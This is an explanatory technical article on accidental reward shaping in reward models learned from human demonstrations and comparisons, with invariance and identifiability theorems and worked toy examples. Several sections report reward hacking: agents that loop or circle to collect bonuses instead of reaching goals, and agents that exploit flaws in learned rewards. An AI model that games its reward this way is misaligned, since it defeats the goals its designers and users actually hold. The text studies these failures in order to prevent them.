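# Accidental reward shaping in learned reward models: effects on exploration and reward hacking

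## What reward shaping is and how rewards are learned

Reward shaping is extra reward that guides a learning system toward a goal it has not yet reached. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program called the agent acts, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Engineers were adding this guidance by hand in the 1990s. Today they often learn the whole reward from people instead, by observing what people do or asking which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. The learned reward can contain shaping that nobody intended, because people tend to judge behaviour by where it is heading, while the standard learning methods treat those judgements as a record of what the behaviour has already achieved.

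### States, rewards and values

Suppose a robot has to cross an office building to reach its charger. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is mostly the robot's position. An action is a move the robot can make, such as a step toward the charger or away from it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After every action, the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward is 1 if the robot has just docked, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise.

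If the building's owners care only about docking, this is the true reward, the function that expresses what the people concerned want. In most real tasks, nobody can observe the true reward or write it out in full. The example is useful because here we can do both.

Rewards that come sooner usually count for more. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and each reward is multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards along a course of behaviour. If γ is 0.9 and the robot starts two steps from the charger, walking straight there brings rewards of 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. From three steps away, the return is 0.81. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, examines the extreme values of γ in a similar corridor. With γ = 0, only the last move into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, a step the wrong way doesn't lower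 the return, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later.

The value of a state is the return expected from that state onward under a given policy, and the optimal value is the return expected under the best policy. So the optimal value of standing two steps away is 0.9, even though the robot has received no reward there and will receive none on its next step. Most problems with learned rewards come from confusing reward with value.

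Optimal advantage scores actions. It is the difference

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the optimal value of state s, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. If the robot steps back from two steps away to three, the best it can then hope for is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The optimal advantage of that step is therefore about −0.17. The step toward the charger has an optimal advantage of 0, as the best action in any state always does.

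### Extra reward for progress

A robot that starts by moving at random will soon reach its charger in a single corridor, but in a building with forty rooms it may go a very long time without docking. Until it docks, every reward is 0, which gives it almost nothing to learn from. This is usually called sparse reward, and it is the main reason designers add shaping. The obvious choice is a bonus for every step toward the charger.

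Suppose the bonus is 0.1, with no penalty for a step back. From two steps out, walking to the charger now returns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09, while pacing forward and back forever returns about 0.53. Docking is still the better choice, and the robot gets feedback from its first steps. If the bonus is raised to 0.5, docking returns 1.85 and pacing returns 2.63, so the best policy under the new reward never charges the robot.

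This problem also occurs in practice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus that rewarded moving closer to the goal but did not penalize moving away, using small grid-navigation tasks. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted bonus of about 2.0, the same order of magnitude as reaching the goal.

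Sutton and Barto argue in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward should specify what people want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Practitioners have been less strict, partly because agents learn slowly from sparse rewards and partly because there is a safer way to add bonuses. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, leaves the best policy unchanged. The potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, such as minus the distance to the charger. A bonus that can't be written in this form, such as the robot's 0.5 per forward step, is non-potential shaping.

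### Learning the reward from people

Writing a good reward by hand is hard, even without shaping. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on reward functions from published work on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. The alternative is to fit a function, called a learned reward model, to human data and train the agent on its scores.

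Rewards can be learned from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), takes behaviour that is presumably optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. For example, someone steers the robot to its charger a few times, and the method searches for rewards that would explain the route. A great many would, including a single reward at the charger and a small reward for every metre of progress towards it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Researchers choose among the possible rewards by adding a further preference, for example for the reward that implies the least beyond what the demonstrations show.

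Demonstrations also need someone who can do the task, and few people can demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body should move. Comparisons are easier for people to provide. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters could also call the clips equally good or impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds on average to answer, and each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

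To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley-Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of clip A. The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. If the sums are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent trains on rewards from the current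 model, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare.

*RENEW* (2026) still presents the same formula as the standard way to learn from preferences between clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes its use for language models, where the prompt serves as the state, the response is the action, and people compare two responses to the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues also point out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. For clips of equal length, adding the same amount to the reward of every step changes none of the predictions. In its usual form, the formula assumes that people compare two clips only by the reward collected within them, which is called the partial return model.

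### Shaping that nobody designed

Suppose raters now see two clips of the robot. In clip A it takes two steps toward the charger, in clip B it takes two steps away, and it doesn't dock in either. The true reward inside each clip is 0, so a rater who fitted the partial return model would have no preference. Christiano and colleagues built simulated raters that followed this model, and on Atari games with sparse rewards they fairly often declared a tie. Real people would probably mostly pick clip A.

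Suppose 73 out of 100 do. The reward model must then score the clips 1 point apart, even though their true rewards are equal. It could fit the raters' answers by giving half a point for each step forward and nothing for a step back, which is the bonus that made the robot pace. It could fit them equally well by giving a quarter of a point for a step forward and minus a quarter for a step back. If both versions also give 1 point for docking, the second is harmless, because from two steps out docking returns about 1.38 and pacing about 0.13.

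Accidental shaping is shaping of this sort that nobody designed but that is present in a learned reward model. Researchers at first viewed it rather favorably. Christiano and colleagues found that agents did better on some tasks with human feedback than with the real reward, and suggested that the feedback "might provide a better-shaped reward". *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge clips by how far the decisions in them depart from the best ones, the usual fitting procedure approximates optimal advantage, and an agent that treats the result as reward is working with a "highly shaped" reward.

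Marklund and colleagues are much less optimistic. They describe conflating reward and value, which means giving a state reward because people expect good things to follow from it. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes vegetables will cook her more of them, when she would have welcomed a healthier ice cream.

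Accidental shaping is easy to confuse with other problems in a reward. Designed shaping may add the same bonus, but someone chose it, knows it is there and can remove it. This is true even when a language model writes the shaping rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies such rewards and warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delay over finishing, but an engineer can still inspect those bonuses as separate terms. A learned reward model combines the shaping and the goal in one fitted function without separating them.

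Label noise occurs when people answer inconsistently or press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted preference for one clip over another never exceeds 95%. Random errors tend to average out as answers accumulate, but accidental shaping does not, because it comes from something raters do consistently. If raters like to see the robot heading for its charger, adding more raters who share that preference will only entrench the bonus.

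A reward model can also learn a plainly wrong goal. If the lights happened to be on in every clip that raters liked, the model might learn to reward lit rooms, and the robot would stay under a lamp until its battery ran out. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) deals with failures in this general area, where the reward model fits people's preferences but misidentifies the reward. Accidental shaping at least directs the robot toward something people want. The distinction is not sharp, though. Raters who are mistaken about where the charger is will reward progress toward the wrong end of the building, and it is not obvious whether to call that accidental shaping or a wrong goal.

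To judge whether accidental shaping is a problem, we first need to know whether it changes the best policy. One version of the robot's bonus does, and the other does not. Shaping that changes the best policy is misspecification like any other.

Even when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it may affect an agent that is still learning, including which parts of the building the robot explores and which flaws in the reward it finds and exploits. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the learned reward while the true reward falls, and it has occurred in agents that play Atari games on learned rewards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potential-based bonuses on a grid with a line of lava across it. By the 1999 theorem, neither bonus changes the best policy. The bonus based on the shortest walkable path to the goal sped up learning. The one based on straight-line distance gave no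 detectable speed-up and more than doubled the deaths in lava early in training.

The last question is whether accidental shaping hides errors in the reward. A model that highly rewards the robot for every step across the building could still be wrong about the charger, for example by rewarding arrival at the door of the charging room instead of docking. The robot's behaviour would look right for most of the journey.

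## Theorems on which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The cyclist that learned to ride in circles comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). It had to keep its balance and reach a goal, but it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it earned reward while moving closer to the goal and lost nothing while moving away. Marklund and colleagues describe the circles as going around the goal, but the arithmetic is the same.

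Three states are enough to reproduce the problem. From the start S, the agent can only move to M. From M it can go back to S or enter the goal G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Going straight to G returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and looping between S and M forever returns 0.

Now add a bonus of 0.6 for every entry to M. Finishing returns 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Looping collects the bonus on every second step, so it returns

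0.6 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.6 / 0.19 ≈ 3.16

and the best policy never reaches the goal. Solving b/0.19 > b + 0.9 for the bonus b shows that anything above about 0.21 has this effect, even though the goal itself is worth 1.

### The invariance theorem

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces such failures to bonuses that are not potential-based. Write F for the potential-based bonus introduced earlier:

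F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This addition does not change which policies are optimal, whether Φ is a good or a very bad guess about which states are promising.

To see why, follow the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first two shaping rewards, with the second one discounted, are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁))

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state, and after T steps the whole sum has collapsed to

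γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the run continues, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent doesn't choose that state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. If the environment or policy is random, the cancellation holds for every possible trajectory and therefore for the average return.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests. The energy needed to move an object through a conservative force field depends on the end points, not the route between them.

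The proof also shows that the added reward preserves the whole ranking of policies and the gaps between their returns, because it shifts every policy's return from a given state by the same amount. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out that a nearly optimal policy therefore stays nearly optimal, and that optimal advantage does not change. They also credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975, well before the reinforcement learning version.

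In the three-state example, let Φ(M) = 0.6 and let the other two potentials be zero. Entering M adds 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 0.6. Finishing returns 0.54 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9, and each lap of the loop returns 0.54 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0. Both returns are the same as they would be without shaping.

The last column of the table uses each state's optimal value as its potential: 0.9 for S, 1 for M and 0 for G.

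| | No shaping | Bonus of 0.6 on entering M | Φ(M) = 0.6 | Φ = optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move S to M | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Move M to S | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.19 |
| Move M to G | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Return from finishing | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return from looping | 0 | 3.16 | 0 | −0.9 |

With that potential, the reward for each move is its optimal advantage. The right moves earn 0 and turning back immediately earns −0.19, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will behave correctly. This is why Knox and colleagues call a reward that approximates optimal advantage highly shaped. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train anything, so *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) suggests using rough estimates of them. On a grid where a move goes the intended way 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise, the paper uses minus the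 distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can get reward from potential-based shaping by staying in a loop. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to a charger, the discount factor is 0.9, and a robot stands still ten metres away. The shaping gives it 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 10 if it stands there forever. A robot that walks to the charger also gets 10 from the shaping, plus the docking reward. So a reward function isn't necessarily wrong just because it rewards the agent for standing still.

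### What the converse does and does not imply

The theorem also has a converse. If an added reward F is not potential-based, then there is some environment and some true reward for which adding F makes the wrong policy optimal. The course notes *Inverse RL* add that a larger class of added rewards might be harmless once the environment and the true reward are fixed.

Such an environment exists because, if F is not potential-based, two courses of behaviour from some state must collect different discounted totals of F. If every course from a given state s collected the same total c(s), then F(s, s′) + γc(s′) = c(s) would hold for every move, and setting Φ = −c would give F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is potential-based. If the agent can choose between the two courses, and the true reward slightly favours the one with the smaller total of F, adding F reverses the choice.

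At M, the agent collects none of the 0.6 bonus by entering G, but about 2.84 in total by going back to loop. Entering G is better by only 1 under the true reward, so the bonus makes looping the better choice.

The original converse has a weakness, which is that it allows for any environment whatsoever, including ones where the agent can jump from any state to any other. A designer usually knows better than that. They may know that the robot moves on a grid, one cell at a time, and be unsure only about where the walls are. In principle this knowledge might have made other bonuses safe. Jenner and colleagues proved that it doesn't, so long as the agent might have a real choice about where it goes next: wherever two next states are possible, there must be different actions that could lead to them. For a reward that has to work in many buildings, then, potential-based shaping is still the only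 addition with a guarantee. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is safe too, but that isn't an addition.)

### Runs that end

The proof eliminated the term γᵀΦ(s_T) by letting the run continue forever, but most training runs end when the agent reaches a goal or time runs out. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that if a run ends in state s_N after N steps, its shaped return is the true return minus Φ(s₀) plus γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent's choices affect where and when the run ends, so the last term can change the best policy.

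Grześ gives an example with two exits, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with no reward and a potential of 1,000. The agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ and picks the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

This mistake would cancel out in an environment that never ends. An agent that stayed forever in a state with potential 1,000 would receive 1,000γ − 1,000 on every step, and the discounted sum of those penalties is exactly −1,000, which offsets everything it gained by arriving. If the run ends, the penalties stop before they offset the full gain.

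Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward to zero on the final move. That doesn't work, because the same imbalance can then arise between the states just before the exits. Setting the potential itself to zero in whatever state a run ends fixes this. A time limit counts as an ending, so a corridor where time runs out gets a potential of zero for that run, though it can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

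The requirement that Φ(G) = 0 matters even in the three-state example. If S and G have a potential of −3.16 and M has a potential of −2.84, the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives 0.6 for entering M and 0 for both other moves, which is the bonus that made the agent loop. This bonus has the form of potential shaping, and only the requirement that Φ(G) = 0 rules it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) makes zero potential in terminal states part of the definition of potential shaping.

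For learned reward models, the most worrying case is a constant added reward. Suppose the model gives 0.12 too much on every step. This is the same as a potential of −1.2 in every state, since 0.9 × (−1.2) + 1.2 = 0.12, and in an endless environment it would not change the best policy. But if the run stops at G, finishing returns 0.9 + 0.12 × 1.9 ≈ 1.13 and looping returns 0.12 / 0.1 = 1.2, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. Any constant above about 0.11 has this effect. A negative constant can make an agent rush to end the run, even at the wrong exit.

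Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine this constant. Unless it is set some other way, its value in the fitted model is an accident of training, and it can determine whether the agent earns more reward by finishing the episode or by prolonging it. Constants can also affect how well an agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) deliberately add a constant to the potential, because the effect of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates.

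Engineers who design a potential can overwrite its value where runs end. Bahrpeyma notes that they have to do this explicitly when the potential is learned, because training doesn't guarantee the required value there. Accidental shaping is harder to correct because there is no separate potential to overwrite, only a single fitted reward that may or may not contain one.

### Two discount factors

The cancellation in the proof also needs the γ in the shaping reward to be the γ the agent uses, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, state when they define it. Suppose someone builds the shaping with a different factor γ′. The added reward then splits into two parts:

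γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ′ − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term leaves the best policy unchanged. The remaining term gives a bonus for every visit to s′, proportional to the potential of s′, which is the kind of bonus that made looping attractive.

If γ′ = 1 in the three-state example, with γ still 0.9 and the potentials of S and G at zero, the leftover is a bonus of 0.1 × Φ(M) on every entry to M. As shown earlier, looping has a higher return than finishing when this bonus exceeds about 0.21, which happens when Φ(M) exceeds about 2.1. At Φ(M) = 3, looping returns 1.58 and finishing returns 1.2.

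Bringing the agent's discount factor closer to 1 hardly helps. It makes the leftover smaller, but the agent also gives more weight to later laps, and at γ = 0.99 the threshold for Φ(M) is still about 2.0.

The threshold of 2.1 is well above M's true value of 1, but the example raises it by giving S no potential. People who think M is promising will probably think S is fairly promising too. Suppose the potentials overstate the optimal values by 10%, so they are 1.1 for M and 0.99 for S. With γ′ = 1, moving from S to M gives a reward of 0.11, moving back gives −0.11, and entering G gives 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. Finishing returns 0.11 − 0.09 = 0.02, while looping returns about 0.06, because the agent discounts each loss by one step more than the gain before it. The best policy under this reward therefore never finishes. Finishing is still best with the exact values, but not once the overstatement reaches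 about 6%.

The usual way of learning from comparisons creates this mismatch, because the formula from the previous section adds up the rewards within a clip without discounting them, while the agent that trains on those rewards normally discounts them. Suppose raters choose between clips by how much the situation improves from the first frame to the last. A reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) on each step adds up to exactly that improvement, so a model that fits the raters well could contain it. This reward is potential-based shaping with γ′ = 1. The guarantee covers an agent that doesn't discount, provided its runs always end and the potential is zero where they do, but an agent with γ = 0.9 also gets the leftover bonus.

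### Bonuses that are safe in one environment

The converse guarantees only that non-potential shaping changes the best policy in some environment, not in every one. For example, an entry bonus of 0.1 at M is not potential-based when G has a potential of zero, but it leaves the best policy unchanged because finishing returns 1.0 and looping returns 0.53.

Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of changes that leave the optimal policies alone in one fixed environment, under the name optimality-preserving transformations. Let R₁ be the original reward and R₂ the changed one. The two have the same optimal policies if and only if someone can assign a number Ψ(s) to each state such that the expected value of

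R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)

equals Ψ(s) when a is an optimal action under R₁, and is less than Ψ(s) when it isn't. Ψ then serves as the optimal value function for the new reward. This gives a recipe for making harmless changes. Choose any Ψ, pay each optimal action exactly enough to reach it, and pay the other actions less, by whatever amount you like.

For the bonus of 0.1, Ψ is 1 at M, 1 at S and 0 at G. Going back from M gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is below 1, so the condition holds. For the bonus of 0.6, Ψ(S) has to be 1.5. Going back then gives 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is above 1, so the condition fails, as it must.

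An auditor who finds a per-visit bonus in a learned reward still has to compare the size of the bonus with what the agent gives up by collecting it before concluding that the reward is misspecified. What the agent gives up depends on the environment.

It also means the result can change when the environment does. Suppose the door between M and G starts to stick, so that only one attempt in twenty succeeds and a failed attempt leaves the agent in M with no new bonus. From M, trying the door until it opens is worth about 0.34, while looping for the 0.1 bonus is worth about 0.47. The bonus was harmless while the door worked, but it now keeps the agent from ever using the door. Potential-based shaping with the right terminal condition would still have left the best policy unchanged.

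Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action can fail more severely when the environment changes. Suppose a door opens half the time, and the true reward is 1 for getting through and 0 for failing, which averages 0.5 per attempt. A reward of −1 for getting through and 2 for failing also averages 0.5, so under these odds it gives every policy the same value as the true reward does. If the door is then repaired so that every attempt succeeds, each attempt earns −1 under the second reward, and an agent trained on it avoids the goal. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Wherever the two environments behave differently, for any choice of expected rewards in the second environment, there is a reward that produces them and still has the same expected rewards as the true one in the first. The theorem shows only that such a reward exists. A fitted model need not learn it,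 but the best policy for the first environment doesn't rule it out.

Even if the environment never changes, an optimality-preserving change to the reward protects only the best policy, and training often stops short of it. With an entry bonus of 0.2, finishing is still optimal and returns 1.10, but looping returns 1.05, about 96% as much. An agent that settles for 96% of the best score may never reach the goal, which leaves it with a true return of zero. Potential-based shaping can't cause this, because it keeps the gap between finishing and looping at 0.9 whatever the potentials are. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies, because learning algorithms often miss the optimum. This seems to me the more useful standard for judging accidental shaping, although it is much harder to meet.

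Some recent methods deliberately use this extra freedom. Bahrpeyma reviews Generalized Reward Matching, which lets a designer add almost any bonus during a run as long as the method subtracts all of it before the run ends. Another method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, compares the agent's running estimates of true and bonus value and corrects the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very sparse, this method kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than unshaped exploration. Both methods need to know the bonus and the true reward separately, so neither can correct shaping that is already mixed into a learned reward.

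### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential. Researchers who updated their potentials during training at first thought that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. Their shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The agent still gains and loses the same number at each state it passes through, so the sum collapses to minus the potential of the first state at the first moment. They illustrated the result with random potentials that never settle. A fixed potential has the same effect on a simple learner as a different set of initial value estimates, and they showed that this equivalence breaks down once the potential moves.

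Reward models trained on comparisons also change during learning, because new clips keep coming in, but they don't quite fit this pattern. The current version of the model scores each move, so both potentials in that move's shaping term come from the same version. At an update, the potentials from the moves just before and just after it no longer cancel. If the potential of the agent's present state changes from Φ_old to Φ_new at time t, the run keeps an extra γᵗ(Φ_old − Φ_new). It is easier to treat each version as a separate problem with a fixed potential. If the versions differ only by potential-based shaping, and the terminal and discount conditions are met, they all have the same best policy, and updates change only the guidance the agent gets while learning it.

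That condition is hard to check because all of these theorems compare a reward with and without an addition, which requires having the original reward. Bahrpeyma puts reward models that replace the task reward in a different class from shaping because invariance isn't defined for them until someone relates the replacement to the original. For accidental shaping, the addition is the learned reward minus the true reward, with both on the same scale. Researchers can calculate this in a simulation where they wrote the true reward, but elsewhere they have only the human data.

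## Theorems on what human data leave undetermined

Very different rewards can predict exactly the same human demonstrations or choices, and collecting more data can't remove this ambiguity. A learner that fits the data perfectly still returns only one of these rewards. If the rewards that fit differ by shaping, the learner may well return a shaped one, whatever the people who supplied the data had in mind. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity each kind of data leaves.

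### Matching data to uses

The theorems represent each kind of human data as a function f that maps a reward to what people with that reward would do or choose. If R\* is the true reward, a learner with unlimited data observes f(R\*) and settles on some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R\*), which the data cannot distinguish from R\*.

A use of the reward is a function too. For example, g might take a reward and return its best policies. The data are good enough for that use if

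f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

The data are sufficient for a given use only if every change in the reward that can't be detected from them also makes no difference to that use. A change in the reward that doesn't affect one object also doesn't affect anything computed from that object alone. For example, if a person's behaviour depends only on Q\*, demonstrations can't reveal a change in the reward that leaves Q\* the same.

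The framework assumes unlimited data and people who really behave as f describes. Its results are therefore a best case for the learner.

### Demonstrations

A perfect demonstrator who shows every best action reveals only which actions are best. The demonstrations therefore cannot rule out any optimality-preserving change to the reward, including the bonus of 0.1 for entering M in the three-state example.

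Most methods assume a noisier demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA\*(s, a)), where β sets how reliable the person is. At M, the optimal advantage of turning back is −0.19, so with β = 5 the person turns back about 28% of the time. The learner can infer from this rate how bad turning back is, which it couldn't do with a perfect demonstrator. But potential-based shaping doesn't change A\*, so the rate is the same for every potential. A reward of 1 at the goal fits these demonstrations, and so does a reward of 0 for each right move and −0.19 for turning back.

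Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards produce the same noisily rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping and redistribution over next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average, as with the door that gave a reward of −1 for success and 2 for failure. The same result holds under another standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

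Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits papers from 2002 and 2021 with the result that expert behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards for events the expert never encounters can take any value.

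*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the whole family of rewards that fit. Leaving out its dependence on time, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, E averages over next states, and ν is any function of the state that is zero at the end of the run. Each choice of ν is a different shaping, and all of them fit equally well, so the method has to choose. Setting ν to zero gives log π(a|s), a representative that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also considers. This reward scores an action by how often the expert takes it, which makes it about as heavily shaped as a reward can be. The 2025 paper on reward identification uses other preferences, such as one for rewards with few nonzero entries.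 That would suit the robot and its charger, where only docking pays.

This shaping is harmless in the environment where the data came from, because it doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Noisily rational demonstrations leave only these changes undetermined, so they determine the order of all policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that perfect demonstrations determine only which policies are best, and not the order of the rest, except in trivial environments.

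### Comparisons

Suppose people compare full episodes, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to discounted returns. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of a full episode. If every starting state has the same potential, all returns shift equally and the choice probabilities don't change. Otherwise, comparisons between episodes whose starting states have different potentials will reveal the difference.

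Comparisons of fragments are much more informative. A fragment of n steps that ends in state s_n keeps the term γⁿΦ(s_n), so shaping changes its return by an amount that depends on where it stops. Raters who judge only by the true reward inside the clip will make choices that contradict the shaped version. The proof by Skalse and colleagues compares a single move with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If people prefer the move with probability P, its reward must be

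(1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

Repeating this for every possible move recovers the whole reward, with no room for shaping.

| Human data | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential-based shaping; redistribution over next states | Yes |
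| Exact scores for full episodes | Shaping with zero potential at every start; unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full episodes | Shaping with equal potential at all starts; unreachable moves | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all fragments | Impossible moves | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of all fragments | The scale of the rewards and, in some environments, everything but their order and sign; impossible moves | Not always |

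Error-free raters are less useful than noisy ones. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. Error-free raters reveal that 3 beats 1 and 1 beats 0, but not by how much, so the agent can't tell whether the gamble is worth taking. Noisy raters make more mistakes when two clips are close in reward, so their error rates show the size of the gap.

The result for fragments depends on having clips of many lengths, and nobody asks raters to compare a clip with nothing. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, but the three-state example shows that such limits can matter a great deal. Suppose raters only see clips of two steps and judge them by the undiscounted sum of rewards. The possible clips are S–M–S, S–M–G and M–S–M. Add 3 to the reward for moving from S to M, and subtract 3 from both moves out of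 M. Every clip's total stays the same, so no number of comparisons could reveal the change. But the changed reward is the one with Φ(M) = 3 and γ′ = 1, under which an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loops forever.

One-step clips would expose the change. Letting the agent stand still would also expose it, because a clip in which the agent waits at S and then moves to M would total 3 more than one in which it only waits. If an agent can wait in any state, clips of equal length leave only the constant per-step reward undetermined.

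If people follow the partial return model, varied comparisons should produce a reward with almost no shaping in it. If shaping appears anyway, it needs another explanation. People may not follow the model, and might instead judge a clip by the quality of its decisions or by where it ends. There may also be too few comparisons to determine the reward for many moves. Or the network may generalize too broadly and give some of the reward for docking to similar-looking places nearby. All of these are compatible with the theorems, and more comparisons would help only with the second and perhaps the third.

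### Using the reward somewhere else

Engineers often learn a reward function in one environment, such as a simulation, and use it in another. Whether the shaping is still harmless there depends on the reward function's inputs.

Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two buttons. The first lets it into room A and the second into room B. The run ends when it leaves either room, and the true reward is 1 for leaving A and 0 for everything else. If room A has a potential of 1, every other state has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9, then shaping adds 0.9 for entering A and subtracts 1 for leaving it. This reduces the reward for leaving A from 1 to 0.

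A reward function of the state and next state gives the 0.9 for entering room A, while a function of the state and action gives it for pressing the first button. The two functions are equivalent in this building, so demonstrations given there cannot be used to distinguish them.

Then an electrician swaps the wires. With the first function, the robot presses the second button, enters A and collects 0.9. With the second function, pressing the first button still earns 0.9, although it now leads to B, and pressing the second earns nothing, so the robot goes to the wrong room. With the unshaped reward, the robot would have gone to A under either wiring.

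In general, a reward on states and actions can contain shaping only as an expectation over the old environment's outcomes, γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s). If the environment changes so that an action leads to a different state, the agent still receives credit for a state it never enters, and later shaping terms no longer cancel that credit.

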